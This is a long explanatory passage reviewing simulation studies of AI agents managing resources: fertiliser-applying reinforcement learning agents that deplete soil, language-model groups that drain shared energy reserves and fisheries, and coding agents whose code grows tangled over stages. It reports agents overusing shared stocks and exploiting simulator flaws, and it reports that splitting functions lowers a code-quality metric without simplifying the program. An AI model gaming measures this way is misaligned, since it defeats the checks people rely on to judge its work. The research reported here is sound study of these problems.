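An owner who doesn't know how the stock behaves can ruin it, even with perfect patience and unlimited time. Suppose a farmer with γ at 1 believes *r* is 0.08 when it is really 0.04. The farmer correctly aims to keep the stock at half of *K*, but takes 2 per cent of *K* each year, twice what the stock can replace. If nobody measures the stock, it runs out in about 40 years. Valuing the future more would not change the plan, because the farmer already believes the stock will last forever.

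The 15 per cent gain in the USDA comparison reflects a mix of these causes. Its short-sighted farmer considered only the current year's return and failed to respond as the nutrients ran down, so better monitoring might have captured part of the gain without more patience. Coxhead describes a study of vegetable farms in the Philippine uplands in which knowledge of the soil made an even larger difference. When the model allowed for thin soil running out altogether, the ratio of benefits to costs for terraces was several times higher.

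Many farmers understand what erosion is doing to their land, and the research in El Salvador found that ignorance was not a significant obstacle to conservation. Eaton argues that farmers can have sound economic reasons for depleting their land. Slow chemical changes and slow declines in yield, like the one Fisher found on Broadbalk, are harder to notice than erosion.

A falling stock looks the same whatever the cause, but people's responses to changes can help identify it. If a tenant starts liming after seeing a pH test, the problem was probably ignorance. If the tenant ignores the test but starts liming after getting a longer lease, the problem was the short horizon. Engineers can run similar tests on an AI system by separately changing the discount factor γ, the length of the training runs and the information the program receives.

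## Does a program trained on one season mismanage a field over five?

In simulation it does. Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*, trained programs to fertilise maize for one, two or five years. Over five years, programs trained only on single seasons earned 14 per cent less than programs trained on all five. The single-season programs may have earned less because they depleted the soil, or because they had not learned how to treat soil that had already produced a crop.

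### A simulated maize field

CyclesGym is a reinforcement learning environment built around Cycles, a farm simulator from Penn State that calculates day by day how the crop grows and how water, carbon and nitrogen move through the soil. Earlier environments of this kind stopped after one season. Cycles carries the soil's condition over to the next year, so nitrogen that one crop removes is missing for the next.

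The simulation uses historical weather from Rock Springs, Pennsylvania. Each week the program, called an agent, receives data on the crop, soil and weather, and applies between 0 and 150 kg of nitrogen per hectare in steps of 15 kg. Its reward is the value of the harvest minus the cost of the nitrogen. Every agent trained for 3,000 simulated years in total, so those trained on single seasons had as much practice as the others.

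The table shows average annual profit in thousands of dollars per hectare. The agents in the first and third rows trained on periods of the length shown in the column heading.

| How the nitrogen is chosen | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained on the full period | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Agents trained on one season | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.74 |
| Agents trained on the full period, without crop, soil or weather readings | 2.04 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
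| Fixed schedule that comes with Cycles | 1.87 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Fixed schedule based on Pennsylvania farm advice | 1.86 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| No fertiliser | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The last row shows the crop using up the soil's starting stock of nitrogen. The averages imply that the unfertilised field earned 0.74 in the first year, about 0.20 in the second, and an average of about 0.32 a year from the third year on. The first crop apparently took most of the available nitrogen, and later crops relied on what the soil released each year. This stock runs down much faster than the chalk on Broadbalk did, but it is much easier to restore, because a farmer can replace it with fertiliser the next season.

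### Depleted soil or unfamiliar soil?

Like a tenant in the last year of a lease, an agent that trains on one season gains nothing by leaving nitrogen in the ground, whatever its discount factor. Its most profitable plan is to use the nitrogen already in the soil and buy only what the crop still needs. Repeating this plan every year could leave each crop with poorer soil than the one before.

The other explanation is that the agent had never encountered poor soil. Its training seasons probably all began with the same soil, as they did in the crop-rotation test described below. The agent may therefore have kept applying doses that suited the first year.

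The fixed schedule that comes with Cycles lost 0.31 between the one-year and five-year averages, exactly as much as the one-season agents. It gives the same dose every year, even as the crop gets less from the soil. Failing to raise the dose as the starting stock ran out was therefore enough to cause a loss of this size.

The agents trained on five years without any readings received little more than the date and the amount of nitrogen they had already applied, yet they earned 1.99. The one-season agents received readings of the soil's condition and earned only 1.74. Those readings were evidently of little use to agents that had never learned how to respond to low ones.

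The differences among the one-season agents are a further clue. Turchetta and colleagues trained 20 of them, and the uncertainty in their average profit was 0.01 over one year but 0.06 over five. An incentive to empty the soil would have affected all 20 in the same way, whereas nothing in their training determined how they would treat unfamiliar soil, so one would expect their behaviour there to vary.

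Unfamiliar soil therefore seems to explain most of the loss better than soil depletion does, although the two are hard to separate because depleting the soil makes it unfamiliar. Turchetta and colleagues conclude only that multi-year training matters. They report what the agents earned but not how much nitrogen the agents left in the soil.

Researchers could separate the explanations by still training agents on single seasons but starting each season with a different amount of nitrogen in the soil. If these agents earned about 2.03 over five years, the problem was unfamiliar soil, and if their profit fell to 1.74 again, it was the short horizon.

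Tools for testing this already exist. Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, describe a simulated wheat field that can start with random amounts of soil nitrogen. They trained their agents on single seasons and warn that rewards for yield or profit may overlook long-term damage to the soil. Their own agent, rewarded for using nitrogen efficiently, had trouble with soil textures it had not trained on.

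In the other experiment, an agent trained on five years would take over a field that a one-season agent had managed for four. If the five-year agent earned less in the fifth year than it did on its own field, the difference would measure the cost of the one-season agent's depletion of the soil. Equal earnings would mean that the one-season agent had not used up anything important.

### Soil readings or crop history?

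Turchetta and colleagues also trained agents to choose between maize and soybeans each spring, for nearly two decades and without fertiliser. Soybeans are legumes, so they leave some nitrogen for the next crop. One group of agents received measurements of soil nitrogen, while the other received only a record of the crops it had planted.

The agents with only the crop history did slightly better. They earned $1,360 per hectare a year in the training weather, compared with $1,350 for the agents that saw soil nitrogen. In later years' weather they earned $1,310 compared with $1,290, and at a second Pennsylvania site $1,240 compared with $1,180. These differences are small, and each group had five training runs. In the hardest test, which combined the second site with a longer period, the agents that saw soil nitrogen earned $10 more. A fixed rotation of two soybean crops and one maize crop earned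 more than either group in that test, at $1,190.

The researchers suspect that the nitrogen measurements missed the soybean remains in and on the ground, which feed the next crop as they rot. The presence of these remains can be inferred from the crop history. At Qiyang, too, people could measure several soil properties and miss the one that mattered. But the history was so informative partly because every simulated field started with the same soil, whereas two real fields with the same recent crops can differ greatly. A short list of crops may also have been easier to learn from than a set of soil measurements.

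Both groups learned to grow mostly soybeans and only occasionally maize, since maize grew poorly when planted two years in a row. They were rewarded only for profit, but training lasted long enough for depleted soil to reduce that profit, so they learned to avoid depleting it. This took little sacrifice, however, because growing soybeans every year was nearly as profitable.

### Newer simulators and language models

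Training over several years does not always produce good management. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) presents a simulator with 23 annual crops and two perennial ones. Standard learning algorithms easily beat a simple schedule of nitrogen and water over one season of wheat, but they failed to match such a schedule over three seasons of jujube, a fruit tree. Trees differ from wheat in other ways, so the longer period may not be the only cause.

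Long periods are also slow to simulate. Simulating three years of jujube growth takes about two seconds, and Solow and colleagues note that an algorithm may need millions of runs. A million runs, one after another, would take about 23 days.

Gui, Zheng and colleagues reported a similar rotation test with language models in *AgriManager* (November 2026), using Cycles over a 19-year period. Each year the model read the crop prices, soil nitrogen and recent harvests, then chose corn or soybeans and a planting week. The task was to maximise total revenue and included no production costs. They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after reinforcement learning on this task.

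| How the crop is chosen | Revenue over 19 years ($) |
|---|---|
| Trained language model, answering directly | 29,834 |
| Trained language model, reasoning first | 29,826 |
| Alternating corn and soybeans | 28,555 |
| Trained conventional neural network | 28,369 |
| Untrained language model, answering directly | 20,451 |
| Untrained language model, reasoning first | 13,752 |
| Corn every year | 10,891 |

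The alternation rule starts with whichever crop has the higher price and then switches every year. It ignores the soil, yet it earned 96 per cent as much as the trained language model. Corn on the untreated Morrow Plots also did much better in rotation with soybeans than when grown every year. The rule plants in the same week every year, so the trained model's small lead may come from better planting dates rather than better soil management.

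The untrained model did badly even though it was told to maximise revenue over the whole rotation and to consider how each choice would affect later years, and was also told that soybeans can build up nitrogen for later crops. Even when it reasoned before answering, it earned less than half as much as the simple rule. In an example from Gui and colleagues, a soybean crop brings in about $1,000, so growing soybeans every year would have earned roughly $19,000 at those prices. The model presumably planted corn too often on soil short of nitrogen.

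So telling this model to plan for 19 years was a poor substitute for training it on 19 years of results. It has about four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, which might follow the same instructions much better.

The trained language model's lead over the conventional network is also uncertain. On several one-season tasks, the conventional network matched or beat the language model after more intensive training on the same data, but Gui and colleagues did not test this over 19 years.

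Soil readings can still be useful, despite the success of the alternation rule. In a one-season maize task, the trained language model scored between 4.4 and 5.4 with readings of soil nutrients and moisture, on a scale where a cautious set of farming rules scores 1. Without those readings, its score fell to 0.9. Fertiliser and water cost money in that task, and the model no longer had the information to match them to the crop's needs.

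Evidence on larger models covers only one season. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna manage a simulated wheat crop for 241 days. Without any training on the task, the agents did about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning, and better after the researchers changed the weather, site and soil. They also used a fraction of the fertiliser. They may have used it more efficiently, or the wheat may have drawn on nutrients already in the soil. A second and third season would help to distinguish the two.

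### From simulation to the field

Turchetta and colleagues draw no conclusions about real farms. That caution is warranted, since training also rewards strategies that work only because of the simulator's mistakes. Their soybean agents may have learned one. They usually planted around the beginning of April, because a longer season gave larger yields. A late frost could kill a crop planted that early, but this never happened in the simulation, and the researchers suspect that Cycles underestimates damage from cold.

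The profit figures also overstate the agents' performance. In the main fertiliser test, the reward did not include the cost of labour and machinery, so the agents fertilised more often than most farmers would. Many also applied much more nitrogen than the fixed schedules, which probably allow for environmental rules. CyclesGym can impose limits on fertiliser and pollution, but these agents trained without them.

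The simulator may leave out some kinds of damage. Turchetta and colleagues describe Cycles as modelling water, energy, carbon, nitrogen and plant growth, and do not mention acidity. An agent that acidified its field, as urea did at Qiyang, might therefore lose nothing in the simulation. Five years would also be too short to reveal most of the slow losses in the crop trials.

Some agents have begun to advise on real crops. In *Interoperable agricultural digital twins with reinforcement learning intelligence*, Kallenberg, Baja and colleagues describe a winter wheat pilot that uses field measurements of leaf area and growth stage to keep a simulation consistent with the actual crop. An agent trained in simulation then recommends fertiliser, in one example 60, 80 and 60 kg of nitrogen between March and May. The measurements would help to detect a crop that was falling behind, but finding out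 whether the agent's advice depletes the field would also require soil samples over several years.

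## Do AI agents use up a shared resource they will need later?

Groups of language models have repeatedly drained shared resources in simulations, even when they were told that this would hurt them later. In the crop experiments, each agent had its own field and kept whatever it left in the soil, but when several agents share a stock, the others can take what one leaves. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents a shared store of electricity. The agents preserved it only when it refilled fast enough that they didn't have to limit their use.

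### A reserve that refills and a capacity that wears out

Four copies of the same model each ran a simulated household that generated some of its own power. Each day, a household had 7.25 kWh to spare, which it could put into its own battery or the shared reserve. Each night, it needed 10 kWh but could reduce that by up to 3 kWh by switching things off. It used its battery first and could then draw on the reserve. If the reserve ran out, the household had to buy expensive power from the grid. The batteries held some extra charge on the first night, but after that the four households together needed 11 kWh a night more than they generated.

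The experiment has two stocks, the energy in the reserve (*S*) and the reserve's capacity (*K*). The energy regrows each day by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), the curve from the fisheries example, so regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty. Capacity starts at 60 kWh. It shrinks when use is heavy or when the reserve falls below 30 per cent of capacity, and it recovers slowly when use is light.

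The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going "for as long as the run lasts", while limiting grid purchases and the demand it switched off. It warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce future capacity for everyone, including that agent, but it did not ask the agents to cooperate or to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others took. They had the reserve's current level and expected regrowth, but not its earlier levels or the length of each run, which was 24 rounds.

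### What happened when regrowth slowed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how fast the reserve regrew and kept the households' needs the same. They ran each model ten times at each setting. The table shows the "reserve gap", which measures how far the reserve fell below half its capacity, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The column headings give the most the reserve could regrow in a day. The last three rows are calculations rather than model runs.

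| Who uses the reserve | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Self-interested users, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Self-interested users, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One planner, γ = 0.90 or 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reserve held up as long as regrowth could match the 11 kWh that the households needed. When regrowth was limited to 10 kWh, the reserve fell below half full, the level at which it regrows fastest, between rounds 8 and 12. When the limit was 9.17 kWh, this happened between rounds 5 and 7. Below half, each loss slowed regrowth, so the decline sped up. In 29 of the 30 runs at the slowest regrowth setting, the reserve became practically empty, on average in round 14 with Grok and round 20 with GPT. No group rebuilt it.

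At the slowest regrowth setting, the households bought between 93 and 99 per cent of their grid power in the second half of the run. These purchases averaged 17 kWh per run with GPT, 28 with Grok and 40 with Gemini. The reserve also lost 5 to 7 kWh of capacity, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 kWh when regrowth could just match the households' needs.

Grid purchases understate the loss, because households also went without power by switching things off. The experiment's equations show that to hold the reserve at half, each household would have had to cut its use by about 0.5 kWh a night, or roughly 40 kWh for the whole group over the run. A group that never cut back would run short by about 110 kWh, nearly all of it in the last ten rounds.

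### A planner and four self-interested users

To find out whether the depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks. In one, a planner chooses a single policy for all four households to maximize their total service. In the other, each household chooses its own best policy, given what the others do. Both benchmarks discount later service by γ per round, run indefinitely, and treat a kWh of grid power as twice as bad as a kWh switched off.

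At γ = 0.95, both the planner and the self-interested households keep the reserve at or above its most productive level, so self-interest alone does not necessarily drain it. At γ = 0.90, the planner still preserves the reserve, but the self-interested households deplete it about as much as the language models did. At the two slowest settings, GPT's results fall between those for γ = 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's fall between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's are close to those for 0.90. The models resembled users with an effective horizon of 10 to 12 rounds rather than 20.

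### Why patience may not be enough

The benchmarks at γ = 0.90 show the difference between sole and shared use, since the same discount factor leads one planner to save the reserve and four separate users to drain it. A small change to the rule for a single owner explains why. Under that rule, a unit left in the stock is worth γ(1 + *F*′(*S*)) today. Suppose that other users take a fraction *q* of whatever one user leaves. The unit is then worth only

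γ(1 − *q*)(1 + *F*′(*S*))

so the user behaves like a sole owner whose discount factor is γ(1 − *q*).

In the harvest example, the stock grows by at most 4 per cent a year, and a sole owner with γ at 0.99 keeps it at 37 per cent of *K*. If others take 5 per cent of what a user leaves each year, that user's effective discount factor falls to 0.94, and the best plan is to take everything at once. Raising γ to 1 would bring the effective factor only to 0.95, which is still too low to justify leaving any of the stock. More patience may be enough to stop a sole owner from depleting the stock, but a user who expects others to take what is left needs some assurance that they will hold back too.

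How much others can take depends on the rules. In the energy experiment, a household could draw no more than it needed that night, which limited how much of another's savings it could use. This probably helps explain why fairly patient, self-interested users preserve the reserve in the benchmark. The households could not see one another's behaviour. When users can, they have a further reason for restraint, because anyone who takes too much can expect the others to do the same.

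*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent that respects a shared resource soon loses out to agents that do not. In one of its examples, a team of AI agents shares a pool of credits for an online service. Overuse can stop that day's work but, unlike overuse of the energy reserve, does not reduce what is available the next day, because the pool resets daily.

### Impatience, poor forecasting or poor coordination?

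Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the groups behave like impatient optimisers, but do not claim to have measured how much the agents value the future. They acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

Grok's close match with γ = 0.90 is weaker evidence of impatience than it seems. If every household draws whatever it lacks each night, the experiment's equations give the following results at the slowest regrowth setting: average requests of 1.11 times the maximum regrowth over the first 12 rounds, an empty reserve in round 14, and a gap of 0.58. The Grok agents' results were the same on all three measures, so they apparently never held back while any of the reserve remained. A very impatient planner would do this, but so would an agent that did not plan. The same habit would leave the reserve intact when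 regrowth is ample, so the good results at those settings do not show that the agents were protecting it.

Another test gives evidence against explaining the models' behavior by a fixed degree of impatience. The researchers made the reserve regrow almost as fast as in the easiest setting but raised the households' combined need to 16.2 kWh, so that need again exceeded regrowth by a fifth. Self-interested users with γ at 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.19, but the models had gaps of 0.63 to 0.72. The discount factors that fit the models in the main experiment therefore do not fit them here.

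Poor forecasting probably explains part of the depletion. The agents did not know how much the other households needed, and had to work out from a single snapshot that the reserve would shrink. When the researchers had the models reason for longer at the slowest setting, Gemini's gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10, but GPT and Grok did no better.

Letting one agent run all four households would remove the coordination problem, and giving each agent a forecast of the reserve would reduce the forecasting problem. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested neither change, but an earlier experiment tested something similar.

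### GovSim and the shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later tests build on. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so a full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Fishing ends for good if the stock falls below 5 tons.

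An agent has much less reason to leave fish when it shares the fishery. A sole owner who leaves a ton that has room to grow gets two tons the next month, so restraint is worthwhile for any γ above 0.5. If five agents then split those two tons equally, the agent that left the ton gets back only 0.4 tons. No amount of patience would make that worthwhile without some agreement or a way to respond to overfishing.

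Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but its groups lasted the full 12 months in only 53 per cent of runs. Most models lasted less than two months on average.

Coordination was only part of the problem. When the researchers asked models to choose a harvest without a group, they chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. In another test, groups survived four months longer on average when the researchers reminded each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The reminder provided a forecast, but it may also have improved coordination by giving all five agents the same number to settle on.

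The better models overused the resource 22 per cent more when they could not communicate. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, also ran GovSim without communication, using a newer model, Qwen3.5. With ordinary reasoning instructions, groups lasted an average of 27 per cent of the 12 months. With three methods that had agents predict one another's behaviour, the averages were 16, 32 and 47 per cent. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

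Yuan and colleagues instead told agents to work out how to divide the resource and to take the share that matched their own label, and groups then lasted 85 per cent of the time. The instructions didn't tell agents to care more about the future, which suggests that the improvement came from better coordination. Larger groups did worse. With 50 agents and the same resource, groups lasted only a little over half the time with this method and almost never lasted with any other.

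Agents' beliefs about one another also matter. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements about the agents' relationships to the prompt without changing the fishing task. They tested 12 combinations of model and type of relationship, such as trust. In ten of these, groups of three agents with friendly relationships managed the lake clearly better than groups with hostile ones. But the friendly groups did not reliably do better than groups whose prompts didn't mention relationships.

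### When one agent has more power

A single heavy user can exhaust a shared resource even when everyone else shows restraint. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to established GPT-4o groups, the share of groups that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) studied a similar game with four agents and a pool that doubles each round. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5, preserved the pool in every run. Borah then made one agent a "king", who chose last and could take everything that remained. With a king, GPT-5's groups failed in every run, after about four rounds on average, while GPT-4o's groups survived every run.

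Poor forecasting does not explain these failures well, because the models could identify the better plan when asked but often did not follow it in the game. All six models scored at least 92 per cent on questions offering a choice between taking the maximum immediately and a sustainable plan that yielded more in total. On another test, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable harvest every time, yet its groups with a king lasted only one round.

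The kings had some reason to leave part of the resource, since the rules also credited each agent with a quarter of whatever remained. But the other three agents chose first in the next round, so they could take much of what a king had saved. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah shows lasting to the end, the king took little at first and a large share in the final round. The agents knew how many rounds were left, and these kings behaved much like a patient owner who plans to use up the stock in the last year.

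### Agents that write their own rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents sharing a GovSim lake propose laws, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. The laws could limit catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents or expel members. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and starved if its catch and savings could not cover them. Rehm ran each of eight models five times under every condition.

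| Harvest that the lake can sustain per round (the group needs 35) | No one starved, without laws | No one starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the middle row, the early surplus was just large enough to cover the later shortage, so a group could feed everyone only by saving while the lake was full. Almost no groups did, whether or not they could make laws.

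In the harshest condition, no catch limit could feed all five agents. Success rose to 27.5 per cent both when the models reasoned for longer and when the group started with 100 units in a common treasury. All 11 successful groups with longer reasoning had expelled members, whereas ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five. Without either change, agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Across all three conditions, they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals that came with a preview naming who would have to leave.

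### Newer models

The depletion experiments mostly used small or older models, so they are a poor guide to how the best current models would behave. Newer models still have trouble sharing limited capacity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable.

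In one test, the researchers showed nine agents that still had jobs to finish that a request to the recovered server had succeeded. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose that server, which could handle only six jobs. The other server could have taken two jobs but received none. All five models left some capacity unused in tests like this.

These agents had the right information and no reason to be impatient, but they failed to coordinate. Copies of a model that receive the same information tend to make the same choice. Giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread the requests more evenly and increased the number of completed jobs for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But the servers' capacity was available again every round, however many agents had used it, so the experiment does not show whether the same models would drain a reserve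 that takes many rounds to refill.

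## Do AI coding agents make their own code harder to extend?

AI coding agents, which are language models that can read, edit and run a program's files, usually make their own programs more tangled as they extend them. But the tangles explain surprisingly little of why the agents later fail. Earlier mistakes that the agents never repaired seem to matter more. A coding agent that returns to its own program inherits everything it left there, unlike an agent fishing in a shared lake, where others may take the fish it leaves.

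### One program, many stages

Most benchmarks for coding agents consist of single tasks. An agent receives a program that people wrote, fixes one fault, and passes or fails a set of hidden tests. Like the yield from one harvest, the result shows what the agent can produce now but almost nothing about how its work affects later changes. A clumsy fix can pass every test and still make the next change harder, and the benchmark misses this because the next task starts from fresh human-written code.

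*SlopCodeBench*, which Orlanski, Roy and colleagues released in March 2026 and have since revised, is closer to a repeated trial on one plot. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, or "checkpoints", for a total of 196. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first stage, and at each later stage it receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of the conversation in which it wrote that code.

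In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The second stage adds support for two more programming languages, the third adds searches by code structure, and the fifth adds another three languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through the first version has to rework it twice. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it in later stages.

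### Measuring the decline

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overgrown functions. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.)

The complexity of a function is the number of independent routes through it, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions it makes. Each function has a "mass":

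mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass found in functions with a complexity above 10. In the invented example below, an agent adds a feature by writing more branches into an existing search function.

| Function | Before | Mass | After | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the input | 4 × √16 | 16 | 4 × √16 | 16 |
| Check the input | 6 × √25 | 30 | 6 × √25 | 30 |
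| Search | 9 × √36 | 54 | 14 × √64 | 112 |
| Total | | 100 | | 158 |

Erosion was zero before the change because no function had a complexity above 10. Afterwards it was 112/158, or 0.71. If the agent had put the feature in a new function of modest size, erosion would have stayed at zero. But splitting the search function into two, with complexities of 7 and 8, would also bring erosion back to zero without changing the program's decisions.

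### What happened over the stages

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, telling them only to solve the problem and keep track of the software it depended on. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent had written a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options, although one shared helper would have been enough.

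The average cost of a stage rose 2.2 times from start to finish. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 per cent of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem. This standard is harsh because each stage repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one unrepaired mistake causes every later stage to fail. When only the new tests at each stage are counted, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1 per cent of the stages.

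In SlopCodeBench, the pass rate on core features fell from 64.6 per cent at the start to 35.5 per cent at the end as the code worsened, whereas harvests on the Morrow Plots rose while the soil declined. The worsening code may not have caused the drop, since the later requirements may have been harder. SlopCodeBench has no control comparable to Broadbalk's untreated strip, such as a run of the same late stage starting from clean code.

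### Do human projects decline too?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 past versions of each. Average erosion was 0.34 in the projects' latest versions and 0.68 in the agents' code, while average verbosity was 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Erosion rose in 53 per cent of the human projects for which they could measure a trend, and fell or held steady in the rest.

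They also report that erosion grew about five times as fast in agents' code as in human projects, by 0.026 per stage compared with 0.005 per sampled version. That ratio is hard to interpret because a stage adds a set of features to a small, new program, while two sampled versions of a human project could be a day or several years apart. The difference in how often erosion rose is better evidence because it depends less on the size of each step.

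### A better start or a slower decline?

Orlanski and colleagues tried two sets of instructions meant to improve quality, repeating each set at every stage. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as huge functions and needless checks. The other told the agent to plan before writing and to tidy up afterwards. The table gives the average erosion over all stages and the percentage of checkpoints at which the model passed every test.

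| Model | Erosion: plain | Habits to avoid | Plan first | Passed: plain | Habits to avoid | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The revised paper's abstract reports an initial gain of up to a third. That is close to the largest initial reduction in verbosity, 34.8 per cent, but understates the largest initial reduction in erosion, 62.3 per cent.

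The instructions did little to slow the decline, which still averaged 1.3 percentage points per stage. GPT 5.4 was an exception, as its code improved from start to finish when it was given the list of bad habits. The instructions also raised costs by about 12 per cent and slightly lowered the share of checkpoints passed.

A better start is still useful, but it only delays the point at which code reaches a given level of erosion. At the agents' average rate of 0.026 per stage, GPT 5.5 would take about 11 stages to lose its initial advantage of 0.28, which is more stages than any problem in the benchmark has. Similarly, fertilised soil on the Morrow Plots held more carbon than the untreated soil next to it, but less than it had held in 1904.

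Feedback during the work can almost eliminate measured erosion. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, ran four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. All agents got reminders to write simple code. After each edit, some also received a list of the functions they had just edited whose complexity was above 6. With reminders alone, average erosion at the end ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the lists as well, it was close to zero for all four models and never averaged more than 0.022 at any stage.

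Much of this improvement came from splitting functions, the loophole in the invented example. Chapados and colleagues merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, and only 8 to 18 per cent of the improvement remained for three of the models. But those models also wrote 14 to 21 per cent fewer branches in total, so their code was somewhat simpler as well as split into smaller functions.

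### Does tangled code cause the later failures?

SlopCodeBench provides little evidence that erosion causes failures, since the correlation between a program's erosion and failure at the next stage is −0.018. Erosion correlates weakly with the cost of the next stage (0.167), while program length correlates much more strongly (0.502). Much of the rise in cost may therefore come from agents having more code to read.

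The feedback experiment is a stronger test, because it changed erosion and kept the problems the same. Correctness did not improve. Agents that received both complexity measurements and reports on untested code passed 1.7 percentage points fewer of the hidden tests at the final stage, with a margin of error from 3.6 points fewer to 0.1 more. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs that agents extend for much longer, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it yet.

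*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing control. The study used 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the same agent had left after the earlier changes. The study covered five coding systems, each with two models.

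Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. Agents had no such disadvantage at the first change, where both versions started from identical code.

In 68 per cent of cases, the agent's code already failed tests from an earlier change, and only 1.9 per cent of those cases ended with every test passing. When the agent's code did pass the earlier tests, building on it was no longer a disadvantage. Agents succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time when starting from their own code and 54.3 per cent when starting from the developers' code, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

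In one example, an agent repeated its own earlier mistake. It had to make a program accept text directly instead of from a file, and it split the text in a way that lost the line endings. When it was next asked to add a similar feature elsewhere, it read its faulty code and copied the method. The same agent got the second task right when it started from the developers' code.

These agents never saw the tests they had failed, so they had no easy way to know anything was wrong. A team that reruns its old tests after every change would catch many such mistakes. The changes were also small, typically 17 lines, and three in a row may be too few for bad design to matter.

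An earlier experiment did find that agents usually did worse when building on agent-written code, even though that code had passed its tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. They then gave agents a further task on either the rewritten code or the human original. Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 points.

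Complexity did not explain this gap either. When the outcomes on the two versions differed, the clearest clue was that the rewritten code checked its input or handled errors differently, such as by returning a default value where the original would have raised an error. The old tests had missed these differences, and later ones sometimes exposed them. Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures to this cause. Their models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are also older than those in Pan and colleagues' study.

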